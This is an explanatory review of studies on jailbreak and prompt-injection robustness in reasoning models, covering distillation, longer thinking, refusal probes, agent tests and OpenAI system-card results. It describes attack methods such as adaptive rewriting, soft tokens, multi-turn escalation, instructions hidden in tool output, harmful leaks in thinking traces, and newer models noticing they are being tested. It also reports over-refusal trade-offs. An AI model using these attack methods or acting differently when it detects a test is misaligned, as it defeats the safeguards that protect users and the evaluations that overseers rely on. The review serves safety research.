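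A larger student wasn't reliably safer either. With six of the seven teachers, the 0.5B Qwen student had a lower attack success rate than the 7B one. That isn't good evidence that small models are safer, since the 0.5B student solved at most 17% of the maths problems and may often have been too weak to give useful help with harmful requests.

Results were more encouraging against an automated attacker that adapted by rewriting its request up to eight times. It broke the original Llama 1B chatbot in 88% of cases and the student version in 68%. For Qwen 7B, the rate fell from 68% for the original to 18% for the student. The larger student improved far more, which would be expected if capability helps a model use its safety training, but the two students also differed in model family and teacher.

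### Unsafe behaviour left over from the original model

Pathmanathan and Huang then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests where a student's first answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the student could refuse but did so inconsistently.

They suspected that the unsafe answers came from habits the student had before the safety training. To test this, they ran each answer through the student's original and retrained versions and compared the activations at the last token:

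similarity = (h_new · h_old) ÷ (|h_new| × |h_old|)

Here h_new and h_old are the lists of activations in the retrained and original models, and a value near 1 means they point in almost the same direction. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, so the retrained model was processing them much as the original would have.

This suggested a remedy that needs no further training. The student writes eight answers, and the system returns the one with the lowest similarity. Averaged across all teachers and students, this cut attack success by a relative 31% on WildJailbreak, 35% on StrongREJECT and 28% on a third set of jailbreaks. After reinforcement learning, the cuts were 35%, 48% and 22%. Choosing one of the eight at random made almost no difference, and choosing the answer in which the model was most confident raised attack success by 46% to 87%.

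The remedy also reduced general ability, by an average of 8% on maths problems and 11% on a set of knowledge questions, again relative to the previous level. Some students lost more. The 14B student taught by the 14B model dropped from 59.8% to 43.4% on the knowledge questions, while attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 15.4% to 5.7%. The system also has to generate eight answers instead of one. Against the adaptive attacker, it barely lowered the attack success rate, from 68% to 66% for Llama 1B, and left it at 18% for Qwen 7B.

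High similarity doesn't prove that an unsafe answer came from the original model. Safety training changes how a model refuses more than how it complies, so refusals might score low on similarity whatever causes the unsafe answers. The method could just be picking out refusals, including unnecessary ones, and Pathmanathan and Huang didn't test it on harmless requests that look dangerous. However, the same method hardly helped when they compared ordinary chatbots with their pretrained versions, which also differ in how they refuse, and this supports their explanation.

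### How far this applies to frontier models

The finding that reasoning alone doesn't produce robust refusals also applies to large models. R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models of its time, but it was far less safe than o3-mini. These studies found that reasoning training led to a loss of refusals only in open models, the largest of which was the 70B Llama distilled from R1. Still, that loss gives any developer a reason to include safety examples when training a model to reason.

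The ease of the repair is less likely to carry over to frontier models. Most of the improvement from 50 or 1,000 examples was on blunt requests, which frontier models already refuse almost every time. Their remaining failures are mostly jailbreaks, where the small models improved less. Frontier developers also use far more reinforcement learning than any of these studies, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' reproduction fell short.

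Mismatched teachers matter mainly to developers who train small models on the output of larger ones. Leftover behaviour from before safety training could also affect a frontier model, but Pathmanathan and Huang's test for it requires the model's parameters from before and after that training, which the leading developers keep private.

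## Does the thinking itself protect the model?

A model with safety training may refuse a harmful request because it thinks the request through, or because the training changed its parameters enough that it would refuse without thinking. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by varying how long the same model thinks.

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much reasoning they requested from two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI also requests more reasoning to get better answers from these models on ordinary tasks. The researchers didn't train the models against the attacks, and in the text tests they didn't warn the models that an attack was coming.

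### Clear rules and unclear ones

Most of the tasks had an unambiguous rule. In the simplest task, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore all text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply it by 7. Anyone could check whether such an attack had worked, which is rarely true of attacks involving harmful requests.

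The attacks included many-shot prompts, attempts by a language model that learned from up to 25 failures, and soft tokens. A soft token is a list of numbers that an attacker feeds directly into the model in place of a word. This requires access to the model's parameters, but it allows much finer adjustments than text does.

When the attacker's effort was held fixed, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the models thought longer. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings. But attacks meant to make the model multiply its answer by 7 worked better with a little thinking than with almost none, probably because the model needed some thought to follow the attacker's pattern. Soft-token attacks were the hardest to resist. More thinking helped against them in nearly every task, but an attacker with enough unrestricted soft tokens succeeded almost every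 time.

Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT with 35 published jailbreaks. Goodness@0.1, the score against the most damaging tenth of jailbreaks, rose almost steadily as the model thought longer. But when an attacking model could rewrite the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the target thought.

Early on, the attacker usually removed the stated harmful purpose, leaving a question with legitimate uses. The target answered it, and the judge counted this as a successful attack because the answer was still relevant to the original request. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute these successes to a mismatch between the judge and OpenAI's rules rather than to weak robustness. In one example they give, the "harmful" answer was a general account of how people plagiarise, with nothing illegal in it. Their explanation is reasonable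 for such answers, but more thinking can't help where the rules allow too much. OpenAI's later safe-completion training addresses this by judging the answer's content.

In the most realistic test, forty human red-teamers tried to get erotic, extremist, illicit or self-harm content from o1-preview. The model was set to one of five levels of thinking, and the red-teamers didn't know which. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level and then tried each attack on the other four.

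| Measure | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attempt succeeded about 9% of the time at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. With only 20 successes per level, chance could easily shift each average by a fifth. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is therefore probably real, but the three middle levels are indistinguishable. The last row probably exaggerates the benefit, because the lowest level was tested on attacks that had already succeeded against longer thinking, while the highest was tested on attacks that had succeeded only against shorter thinking.

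Attackers can also target the thinking. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the models think less. It worked well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview. A developer could watch for unusually short traces. But at every requested level of thinking except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the longest 5% of traces than in those of median length. The researchers suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, although difficult inputs could also cause both the long traces and the failures.

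The improvements came without training on these attacks, which counts against the view that capability helps only through training aimed at particular attacks. But OpenAI had already given the models safety training, and they relied on rules learned there when handling harmful requests. The maths tasks required less safety knowledge because the prompt stated the rule. But OpenAI had trained o1 to rank instructions by their source, and if o1-preview and o1-mini had similar training, it would have helped them ignore the marked text. Without a comparison model that lacked this training, the experiment can't show how much thinking would have achieved on its own.

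### Thinking in less protected models

Zaremba and colleagues got weaker results with images. One set contained pictures with slight pixel changes designed to make models misidentify them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* points out that these fooled OpenAI's image-reading version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most thinking. The paper argues that a model can only apply a rule to an attacked input if it can still make sense of the input, and that this ability comes from training.

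To test this, the researchers used three versions of LLaVA, a small open model that reads images, each with a different amount of adversarial training. They added computation by repeating an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal. The attacker then adjusted a picture step by step until the model misnamed the object's shape, colour or texture.

| Adversarial training | Steps to break, no instruction | Steps to break, instruction repeated five times |
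|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The instruction gave the heavily trained model the largest gain in steps, both in number and as a percentage. The lightly trained model also improved, from 18.8 steps to 27.2, when the attacker could make only small changes to the pictures.

The researchers also asked models to reason step by step about the 200 pictures from OpenAI's test, since repeating an instruction isn't the same as thinking. Accuracy rose by 11 points in the heavily trained LLaVA, 9.5 in the lightly trained one and 6.5 in the untrained one. With only 200 pictures, the differences between these gains are too small to be reliable. Larger size did not make up for the lack of this training. Reasoning raised accuracy by only half a point in a Llama model with 90B parameters and by five points in a Qwen model with 72B. Identifying objects is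 very different from refusing a harmful request, so this evidence bears on refusals only indirectly.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran text-based tests on 12 open reasoning models with 7B to 32B parameters. They set the length of the thinking trace, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer at once, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

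Longer thinking helped when the prompt contained a clear rule. QwQ-32B ignored instructions hidden in a document about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of thinking and 75% with 16,000. With more thinking, it also kept a secret key from the user more often, with the rate rising from about 60% to 80%. OpenAI's result on prompt injection therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's own safety training.

On harmful requests, more thinking made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it thought. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are too ambiguous for further reasoning to settle. Many open models also had little safety training, so they may have had no clear rule to apply. But Wu and colleagues report only minor fluctuations across the models they tested, which included versions of R1 trained on the STAR-1 safety examples. The requests were also undisguised, so there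 may have been little for extra thinking to uncover.

### When the attacker can read the thinking

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide their models' full thinking traces, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of its thinking. A model may set out harmful information in its thinking and then refuse in its answer, so Wu and colleagues graded the traces separately. Longer thinking made every trace result worse. For the 14B distilled version of R1, the share of traces free of hidden instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of thinking to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, the share of safe traces fell by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model.

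They explain this with the same arithmetic as for repeated jailbreak attempts. If each token has at least some chance p of revealing something harmful, then the chance that a trace of L tokens does so is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, for example, the chance would be about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. The formula assumes that the risk at each token never disappears. If a model settled on refusing and then stopped discussing the details, p would be close to zero for the rest of the trace, and the overall chance would stop growing.

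The harm from unsafe text in a thinking trace depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key in a visible trace is as useful to an attacker as one in the answer, but a hidden instruction does no harm if the model merely quotes it while deciding to ignore it. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, found harmful leaks when it tested three newer open models. The models refused or stayed on task in their answers, but their thinking traces contained the secret or the disallowed content. They still passed standard benchmarks, which grade only the answer.

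Hiding the trace doesn't remove the problem entirely. Wu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its reasoning, and that some models use tools while reasoning. Such a model could take a harmful action before giving its final answer.

### Turning reasoning on in one commercial model

These experiments all varied the length of the thinking. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) instead tested a commercial model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, with its reasoning on and off. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Their attacks lasted several turns, in which the attacker rephrased refused requests, adopted personas or escalated gradually.

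The success rate of these attacks was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning on. Rates for the 15 models in the study ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%, so the rate must have been above 52% without reasoning and below 44% with it. The attacks may therefore still have succeeded often with reasoning on.

Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Cisco made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in about 1,450 conversations, or roughly 97 conversations per model. Even if every attack in a conversation had the same outcome, the random error in the difference would typically be about 7 points.

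It's less certain that the thinking itself caused the improvement. Users see a single setting, but xAI may have trained the model differently for its two modes, for instance by giving more safety examples with reasoning than without. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal. Attack success also doesn't measure whether the reasoning mode refused more harmless requests. Still, thinking seems likely to help against multi-turn attacks, because a model that reviews the conversation can notice where it is heading.

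### An outcome readable from the first token

Ri and colleagues at Princeton examined what happens during the thinking in four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The models did almost perfectly on standard safety tests, so the researchers chose harder ones, with 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. Four classifiers judged each final answer, which counted as a refusal only if at least three agreed that it was one.

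The researchers first asked whether they could predict the answer before any visible thinking. They took the model's activations at the first token of the thinking trace, reduced them to the 100 combinations that varied most between prompts, and trained a probe, a small statistical model, to predict whether the model would refuse:

P(refusal) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w · z + b)))

Here z contains the 100 values, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from prompts with known outcomes. It made its predictions on prompts not used in training.

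The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that the model went on to refuse higher than a randomly chosen one that it answered, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of refusals and the share of answers that the probe predicted correctly, reached 88% at best. A similar probe given only the first word did little better than guessing, so the information came from the activations rather than from an opening such as "I'm sorry".

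The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. This makes sense, because a model can't judge a request until it has processed most of it.

An outcome can be predictable before the model has settled it. Most people could guess that a chatbot will refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, even if the chatbot decides only after careful thought. The probe may likewise detect features that make refusal likely. The researchers had to intervene in the later thinking to find out whether it matters.

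### What the rest of the thinking changes

For each prompt, Ri and colleagues generated eight thinking traces, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length or left it whole, and sampled eight final answers from every resulting prefix. If q is the share of those answers that were refusals, their measure of disagreement is the average of

4q(1 − q)

This is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If each answer were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875. With only the first fifth of the thinking, the average was below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further as the prefixes grew longer. A seven-to-one split scores 0.44, so more than half of the prefixes must have led to eight answers that agreed.

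From this, Ri and colleagues conclude that the models rarely revise the course set by the opening of the trace. However, the measure only shows that answers from the same prefix agree with one another. A model that answers immediately after the cut could confidently give a different answer from the one it would have reached by thinking to the end. The first fifth of a trace is also thinking, and may contain the part that matters. In OpenAI's example of the encoded request, o1 decoded the message first.

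The researchers also compared the models with and without thinking. They sampled 32 answers per prompt in each setting and labelled the prompt by whether most of the answers were refusals. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where the label changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning refuse fewer harmless prompts but help with more harmful ones. It made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both.

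A model that refuses a prompt in 31 of 32 answers without thinking and in only 17 of 32 with thinking has become much less reliable, even though its majority label stays the same. But Ri and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they counted any shift in the refusal rate. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point didn't help either.

The move towards compliance in three models resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found, in which a model reasons its way into helping. GPT-OSS-20B may have refused more because of how OpenAI trained it. If that training included deliberative alignment, the model could well have found more reasons to refuse by recalling safety rules as it thought. But this is only one model, and it also differs from the other three in size, design and pretraining. If rule-based reasoning was the cause, it didn't improve the model's judgement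 on these prompts, since thinking led it to refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

Thinking traces often look more deliberative than this. A trace may lean towards refusing at first and towards helping later. Ri and colleagues had three frontier models label the stance of every sentence in traces from 500 prompts. Between 15% and 34% of the traces, depending on the model, contained at least one change of stance. To measure the effect of a change, they sampled 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the change and 100 from the trace as it stood afterwards.

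Real reconsideration is rare in these models. Most changes of stance, 71% to 92%, had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. With 100 answers on each side, the test would often miss a shift of less than about 14 points from an even split, so some of the changes may have had small effects. Of the changes with a clear effect, 87% to 98% moved the answer in the direction the new stance implied.

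### Adding safety reasoning to the trace

If early decisions dominate, adding text about safety to a thinking trace should mostly make a model refuse more. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that insert reminders while a model thinks and six that train it on safety reasoning. The table shows some of their results for two of the models. SafePath starts the thinking with a short safety reminder. STAR-1, from Wang and colleagues, and STAIR, from Zhang and colleagues, are training methods developed for open models.

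| Method | Qwen3-8B, harmful help | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful help | GPT-OSS-20B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

Nearly all the methods improved one measure and worsened the other. STAR-1 roughly halved Qwen3-8B's harmful help but made it refuse more than seven times as many harmless prompts. Training on the same examples made GPT-OSS-20B far more likely to give harmful help. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the reasoning in these examples, so they may have overwritten safety behaviour that OpenAI had trained into the model. Pathmanathan and Huang similarly found that an unsuitable teacher model made some student models easier to jailbreak.

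These figures also show a weakness in STAIR, whose developers didn't measure over-refusal on XSTest. On Princeton's harder prompts, STAIR increased over-refusal in both models shown here, and it didn't reduce harmful help in GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts are difficult by design, so the error rates are much higher than ordinary users would see.

The reminders also made the models reconsider less. In Phi-4-Reasoning, they cut changes of stance by 78% to 95%. The model refused more often by deciding sooner, although such reminders are supposed to make it deliberate longer.

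### Agents that act first

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can do harm with its first action. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the results of the first agent safety test by Arena, a company best known for ranking chatbots by users' blind votes. Arena published the test on 3 December 2026. It selected 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Arena gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in an environment cut off from the internet, and other models judged the outcome.

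The models complied in about 15% of runs. They complied in 2.1% of runs that began with text and 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call. If every run began in one of these two ways, about half must have begun with a tool call, and those runs would account for more than 90% of the cases of compliance.

The order of events doesn't establish that stopping to think made the models safer. A refusal consists of text, so a model already set to refuse will start with text, while one set to help will start with a tool call. The pattern could also reflect differences between requests, some of which look more innocent than others, or between models, some of which may both call tools sooner and refuse less. The opening text may not involve any deliberation. A better test would run the same model on the same requests and require it to write something before its first tool call in half of the runs.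 If compliance fell in those runs, the order itself would matter.

Arena's repeated runs fit the Princeton finding better. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model, complied in 44.2% of runs. If every run had the same independent chance of compliance, the model would have complied at least once in five runs with about 95% of the requests. It did so with 68.3%. The outcome evidently depended more on the request than on variation between runs, as one would expect if the model settles its response soon after reading the request.

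According to 凤凰网, the model refused in 29.5% of cases only after it had already used a tool. Some of those calls may have been harmless, such as reading a file. But an agent that refuses after its first action may be too late to prevent harm. Arena calls the test a preview, and it hasn't yet covered closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Is an early decision a weakness?

An early decision could mean that a model has learned its rules well. After deliberative alignment, for example, a model might recognise a plainly harmful request as soon as it reads it, and further thinking would only explain the refusal. Ri and colleagues accept this for clear cases and don't treat early predictability as a failure in itself.

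This describes the four models they tested poorly, because the models made many errors. With no added defence, they gave harmful help on 26.5% to 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0% to 44.9% of the harmless ones. Many of their early decisions were therefore wrong, and later thinking seldom corrected them. Ri and colleagues also cite two studies of ordinary reasoning tasks in which the final answer could often be predicted from the first tokens on easy questions, but much less often on hard ones. A model that had absorbed its safety rules should likewise stay undecided longer on difficult requests. In the Princeton tests, the outcome could be predicted early even though the prompts came from difficult benchmarks.

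Attackers can also exploit early decisions. Ri and colleagues set out to extend earlier research on ordinary chatbots, which found that refusals often depend on the first few tokens of a response and that attackers can bypass refusals by manipulating those tokens. If a reasoning model rarely departs from the opening of its trace, a long trace adds little protection against an attacker who can influence how the trace begins.

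The larger commercial models may behave differently. The Princeton models had at most about 20B parameters, and Zaremba and colleagues' red-teamers needed twice as many attempts against o1-preview when it thought longest. The tasks also differed. A model can work out step by step how to ignore marked text or a hidden instruction, because this means applying a stated rule to a confusing input. There is less to work out when judging whether a borderline question is harmful, and a longer trace may only add arguments for the answer the model was already likely to give.

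Ri and colleagues suggest rewarding real deliberation during training, since the models already reconsider effectively on rare occasions. The reward would have to depend on whether a change of stance corrected a mistake, because rewarding every change would teach the model to waver, even on requests it had initially judged correctly.

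## Have successive models from the same developer become harder to jailbreak?

The four models in the Princeton tests came from developers with different training data and safety rules, so it is hard to say what made one safer than another. Successive models from one company differ less in these ways. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, allow such a comparison for 2026. In the cards' jailbreak tests, OpenAI attacks each model without its external filters, so the results reflect the model's own refusals.

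### Little change up to GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its GPT-5.6 models, in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a multi-turn jailbreak test in which the attacker probes the model, adapts to its replies and escalates. Sol resisted these attacks about as well as recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5 Thinking.

The test is strict because a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts. As in Biroli's tests, grading errors add up over many attempts. If a grader wrongly marked one safe answer in 200 as harmful, even a perfectly safe model would pass a 100-attempt test only about 61% of the time. OpenAI expected the results to vary more when the attacker had many attempts, and called them "directional rather than definitive".

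OpenAI's models did not steadily improve at handling harmful requests made without a jailbreak either. They had scored close to the maximum on older tests, so OpenAI now uses difficult conversations based on real ChatGPT use. On requests about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 Thinking answered safely 95.5% of the time, GPT-5.2 97.5%, GPT-5.4 97.1%, GPT-5.5 94.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.4%.

Resistance to prompt injection did improve. In a test with malicious instructions in search results and other tool output, the score rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a similar test with connected apps, it rose from 64.9% to 100% by GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since dropped both tests as too easy for recent models. GPT-5.6's training included attacks by GPT-Red, mostly prompt injections, so the model seems to have become more resistant to the kind of attack it was trained on,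 but not to jailbreaks.

GPT-5.6 was probably still harder to misuse as a complete product. OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. In a later account of its work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had strengthened the filters around GPT-5.6 and then put more work into the model's own refusals.

### The jump to GPT-6

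OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking models, such as GPT-Red, wrote in advance. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
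| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

These figures exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had told the attackers to break earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on their own random 10% of a large set of jailbreaks. If a tester keeps only the jailbreaks that beat the first model, the first will refuse none of them and the second about 90%. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent their performance in real use.

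The GPT-6 models had a second advantage, because half of the prompts came from attackers that had also supplied training data. The other half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training to see whether the robustness would generalise.

The published scores combine the two halves, but limits can be calculated for each half. GPT-6 Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. Even if all those failures were in the half from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra refused 94.6% of that half, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused at most 11.6% of it. Astra's training in biology therefore carried over to a new attacker, though that attacker was also trying to break older models. In cybersecurity, the same calculation is inconclusive. Astra refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar half, but GPT-5.6 Sol could have refused anywhere from 18% to 100% of it.

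The multi-turn test is better evidence because the attacker adjusts to each model. OpenAI used attackers quite different from those in training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models, as did GPT-6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT on 7 October. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on that release, 鲍 writes that both models resisted attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested.

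The improvement was smaller in an outside test. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains 542 biology requests written by experts. Some are too dangerous to answer for the general public, and others are harmless or borderline. With its safeguards in place, Astra refused 82.9% of the dangerous requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered fewer of the harmless ones, 95.3% compared with 99%. The requests were not jailbreaks, and the result includes the effect of the filters.

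### More capability or better training?

GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also had new robustness training, which OpenAI credits for its high refusal rates. The two smaller GPT-6 models help separate the effects of training and capability, because they had the newer training but no clear advantage in capability.

GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI found the two models about equally capable in cybersecurity.

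GPT-6 Luna refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Yet GPT-6 Luna is the weaker model in the areas OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities. It scored lower on all the main biology tests and developed working exploits for 11.6% of the challenges in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, compared with up to 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of prompts accounts for some of this difference. OpenAI also notes that Luna's higher scores may partly reflect a tendency to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones. But Luna did better on the multi-turn test too, where the attackers could adapt to it. A weaker model with newer safety training was therefore probably harder to jailbreak than a stronger one with older training, which is difficult to explain if capability protects a model by itself.

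### Large and small models of the same generation

The three GPT-6 models also had the same types of data and training, so comparing them is close to comparing model sizes under the same safety training. Sol and Luna are presumably smaller than Astra, since OpenAI describes Sol as a lower-cost alternative to Astra and Luna as its fastest and most cost-efficient model.

Astra had the lowest failure rate in all five categories of the fixed jailbreak test. On high-risk biology, its rate was 2.7%, compared with 14.2% for Sol and 26.2% for Luna. The attackers did not originally target any of these models, so the choice of prompts should distort this comparison much less than the one with GPT-5.6.

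Cybersecurity is an exception to the pattern. Luna refused 87.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while the more capable Sol refused 79.8%. That gap is slightly larger than chance would be likely to produce. Luna's general tendency to refuse could explain it.

OpenAI also measured both kinds of error on biology requests without jailbreaks. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates. Dual-use requests are those with both legitimate and harmful applications.

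| Model | Severe requests, unsafe | Dual-use requests, unsafe | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.4% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.2% |

Astra made fewer errors of every kind than Luna, so its better resistance to biology jailbreaks probably came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, rather than from refusing more of everything. The comparison between Astra and GPT-6 Sol is less clear, because Sol was slightly safer on dual-use requests but also refused harmless ones more often.

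In the GPT-5.6 generation, the large model, Sol, had no such advantage. Sol and Luna refused harmless biology requests equally rarely, and Luna was slightly safer on the other biology requests. On requests about violent wrongdoing, Terra answered safely 95.2% of the time, Luna 94.0% and Sol 93.4%. For resisting prompt injection in search results, Terra scored 94.6% and Sol 91.0%.

An advantage for larger models that appears only after better safety training fits the idea that size mainly makes that training more effective, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI didn't report results for GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna on the fixed jailbreak test, so the effect of size can be compared across the two generations only on other kinds of request. The three GPT-6 models could also have received different amounts of "the same types of training." Astra was the only one of them to reach Critical, OpenAI's highest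 risk level for cybersecurity, which gave the company a strong reason to train it more thoroughly.

In the biology tests, GPT-6 Astra gave far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the small drawback that it refused twice as many harmless requests. OpenAI reports no such drawback in its broader safety tests, where all three GPT-6 models handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and were also more helpful with legitimate ones. In ordinary cybersecurity conversations, the average safety score fell slightly, from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.970 for Astra, even though Astra resisted cybersecurity jailbreaks much better.

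### A setback with GPT-6.2

Jailbreak resistance fell in the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026 and described as its most capable models for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's statement that it changed the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning that it made them refuse more. Mowshowitz describes the regression as partly mitigated.

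SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that refusals can disappear and return quickly. An early variant of the model without the biological filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often with their filters off.

SecureBio reported preliminary findings to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have noticed the gap.

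GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities were roughly in line with those of earlier models, better on some of SecureBio's tests and worse on others, and they probably changed little in the week between the report and the repair. Its refusal behavior changed completely, which suggests that the refusals depended on OpenAI's safeguards rather than on the model's capabilities. However, SecureBio's test used harmful requests rather than a range of jailbreaks, so it shows that OpenAI restored the refusals but not how well they would resist jailbreaks.

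### Whether every system still breaks

Experts now need more time to jailbreak models, but they still succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, in every system it tested. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart. The Institute tests models together with their safeguards, so stronger filters may account for much of the increase.

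For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations more access than ordinary users have, including information on which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. An attack counted only if it got the model to give forbidden help. OpenAI then rated it partly by how capable the model remained, since a jailbreak is less dangerous if it leaves the model compliant but incompetent.

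OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Its testers could read the model's thinking trace and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers can't. One part of the search used computation equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the model under attack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. The lower figure for Astra doesn't mean it broke sooner, because the figure covers only part of the search and OpenAI's attackers had become more efficient.

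OpenAI thinks any model based on deep learning will likely have some universal jailbreaks. It says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

### Tests that the developer chooses and the model may recognise

OpenAI wrote the rules, built the attackers and chose the graders for most of these tests. It also changes the tests often and warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 on severe biology requests and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.998 in the September card, but they scored 0.954 and 0.980 in the October figures that 鲍 reports. The gap between them roughly halved in about two weeks, probably because OpenAI had tested different versions or settings.

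Newer models also notice more often that they are being tested. OpenAI had its models repeat tens of thousands of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation and searched their thinking traces for signs that they had noticed. Such signs appeared in 2.56% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.76% for GPT-6 Sol and 8.83% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.75% in the original work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra.

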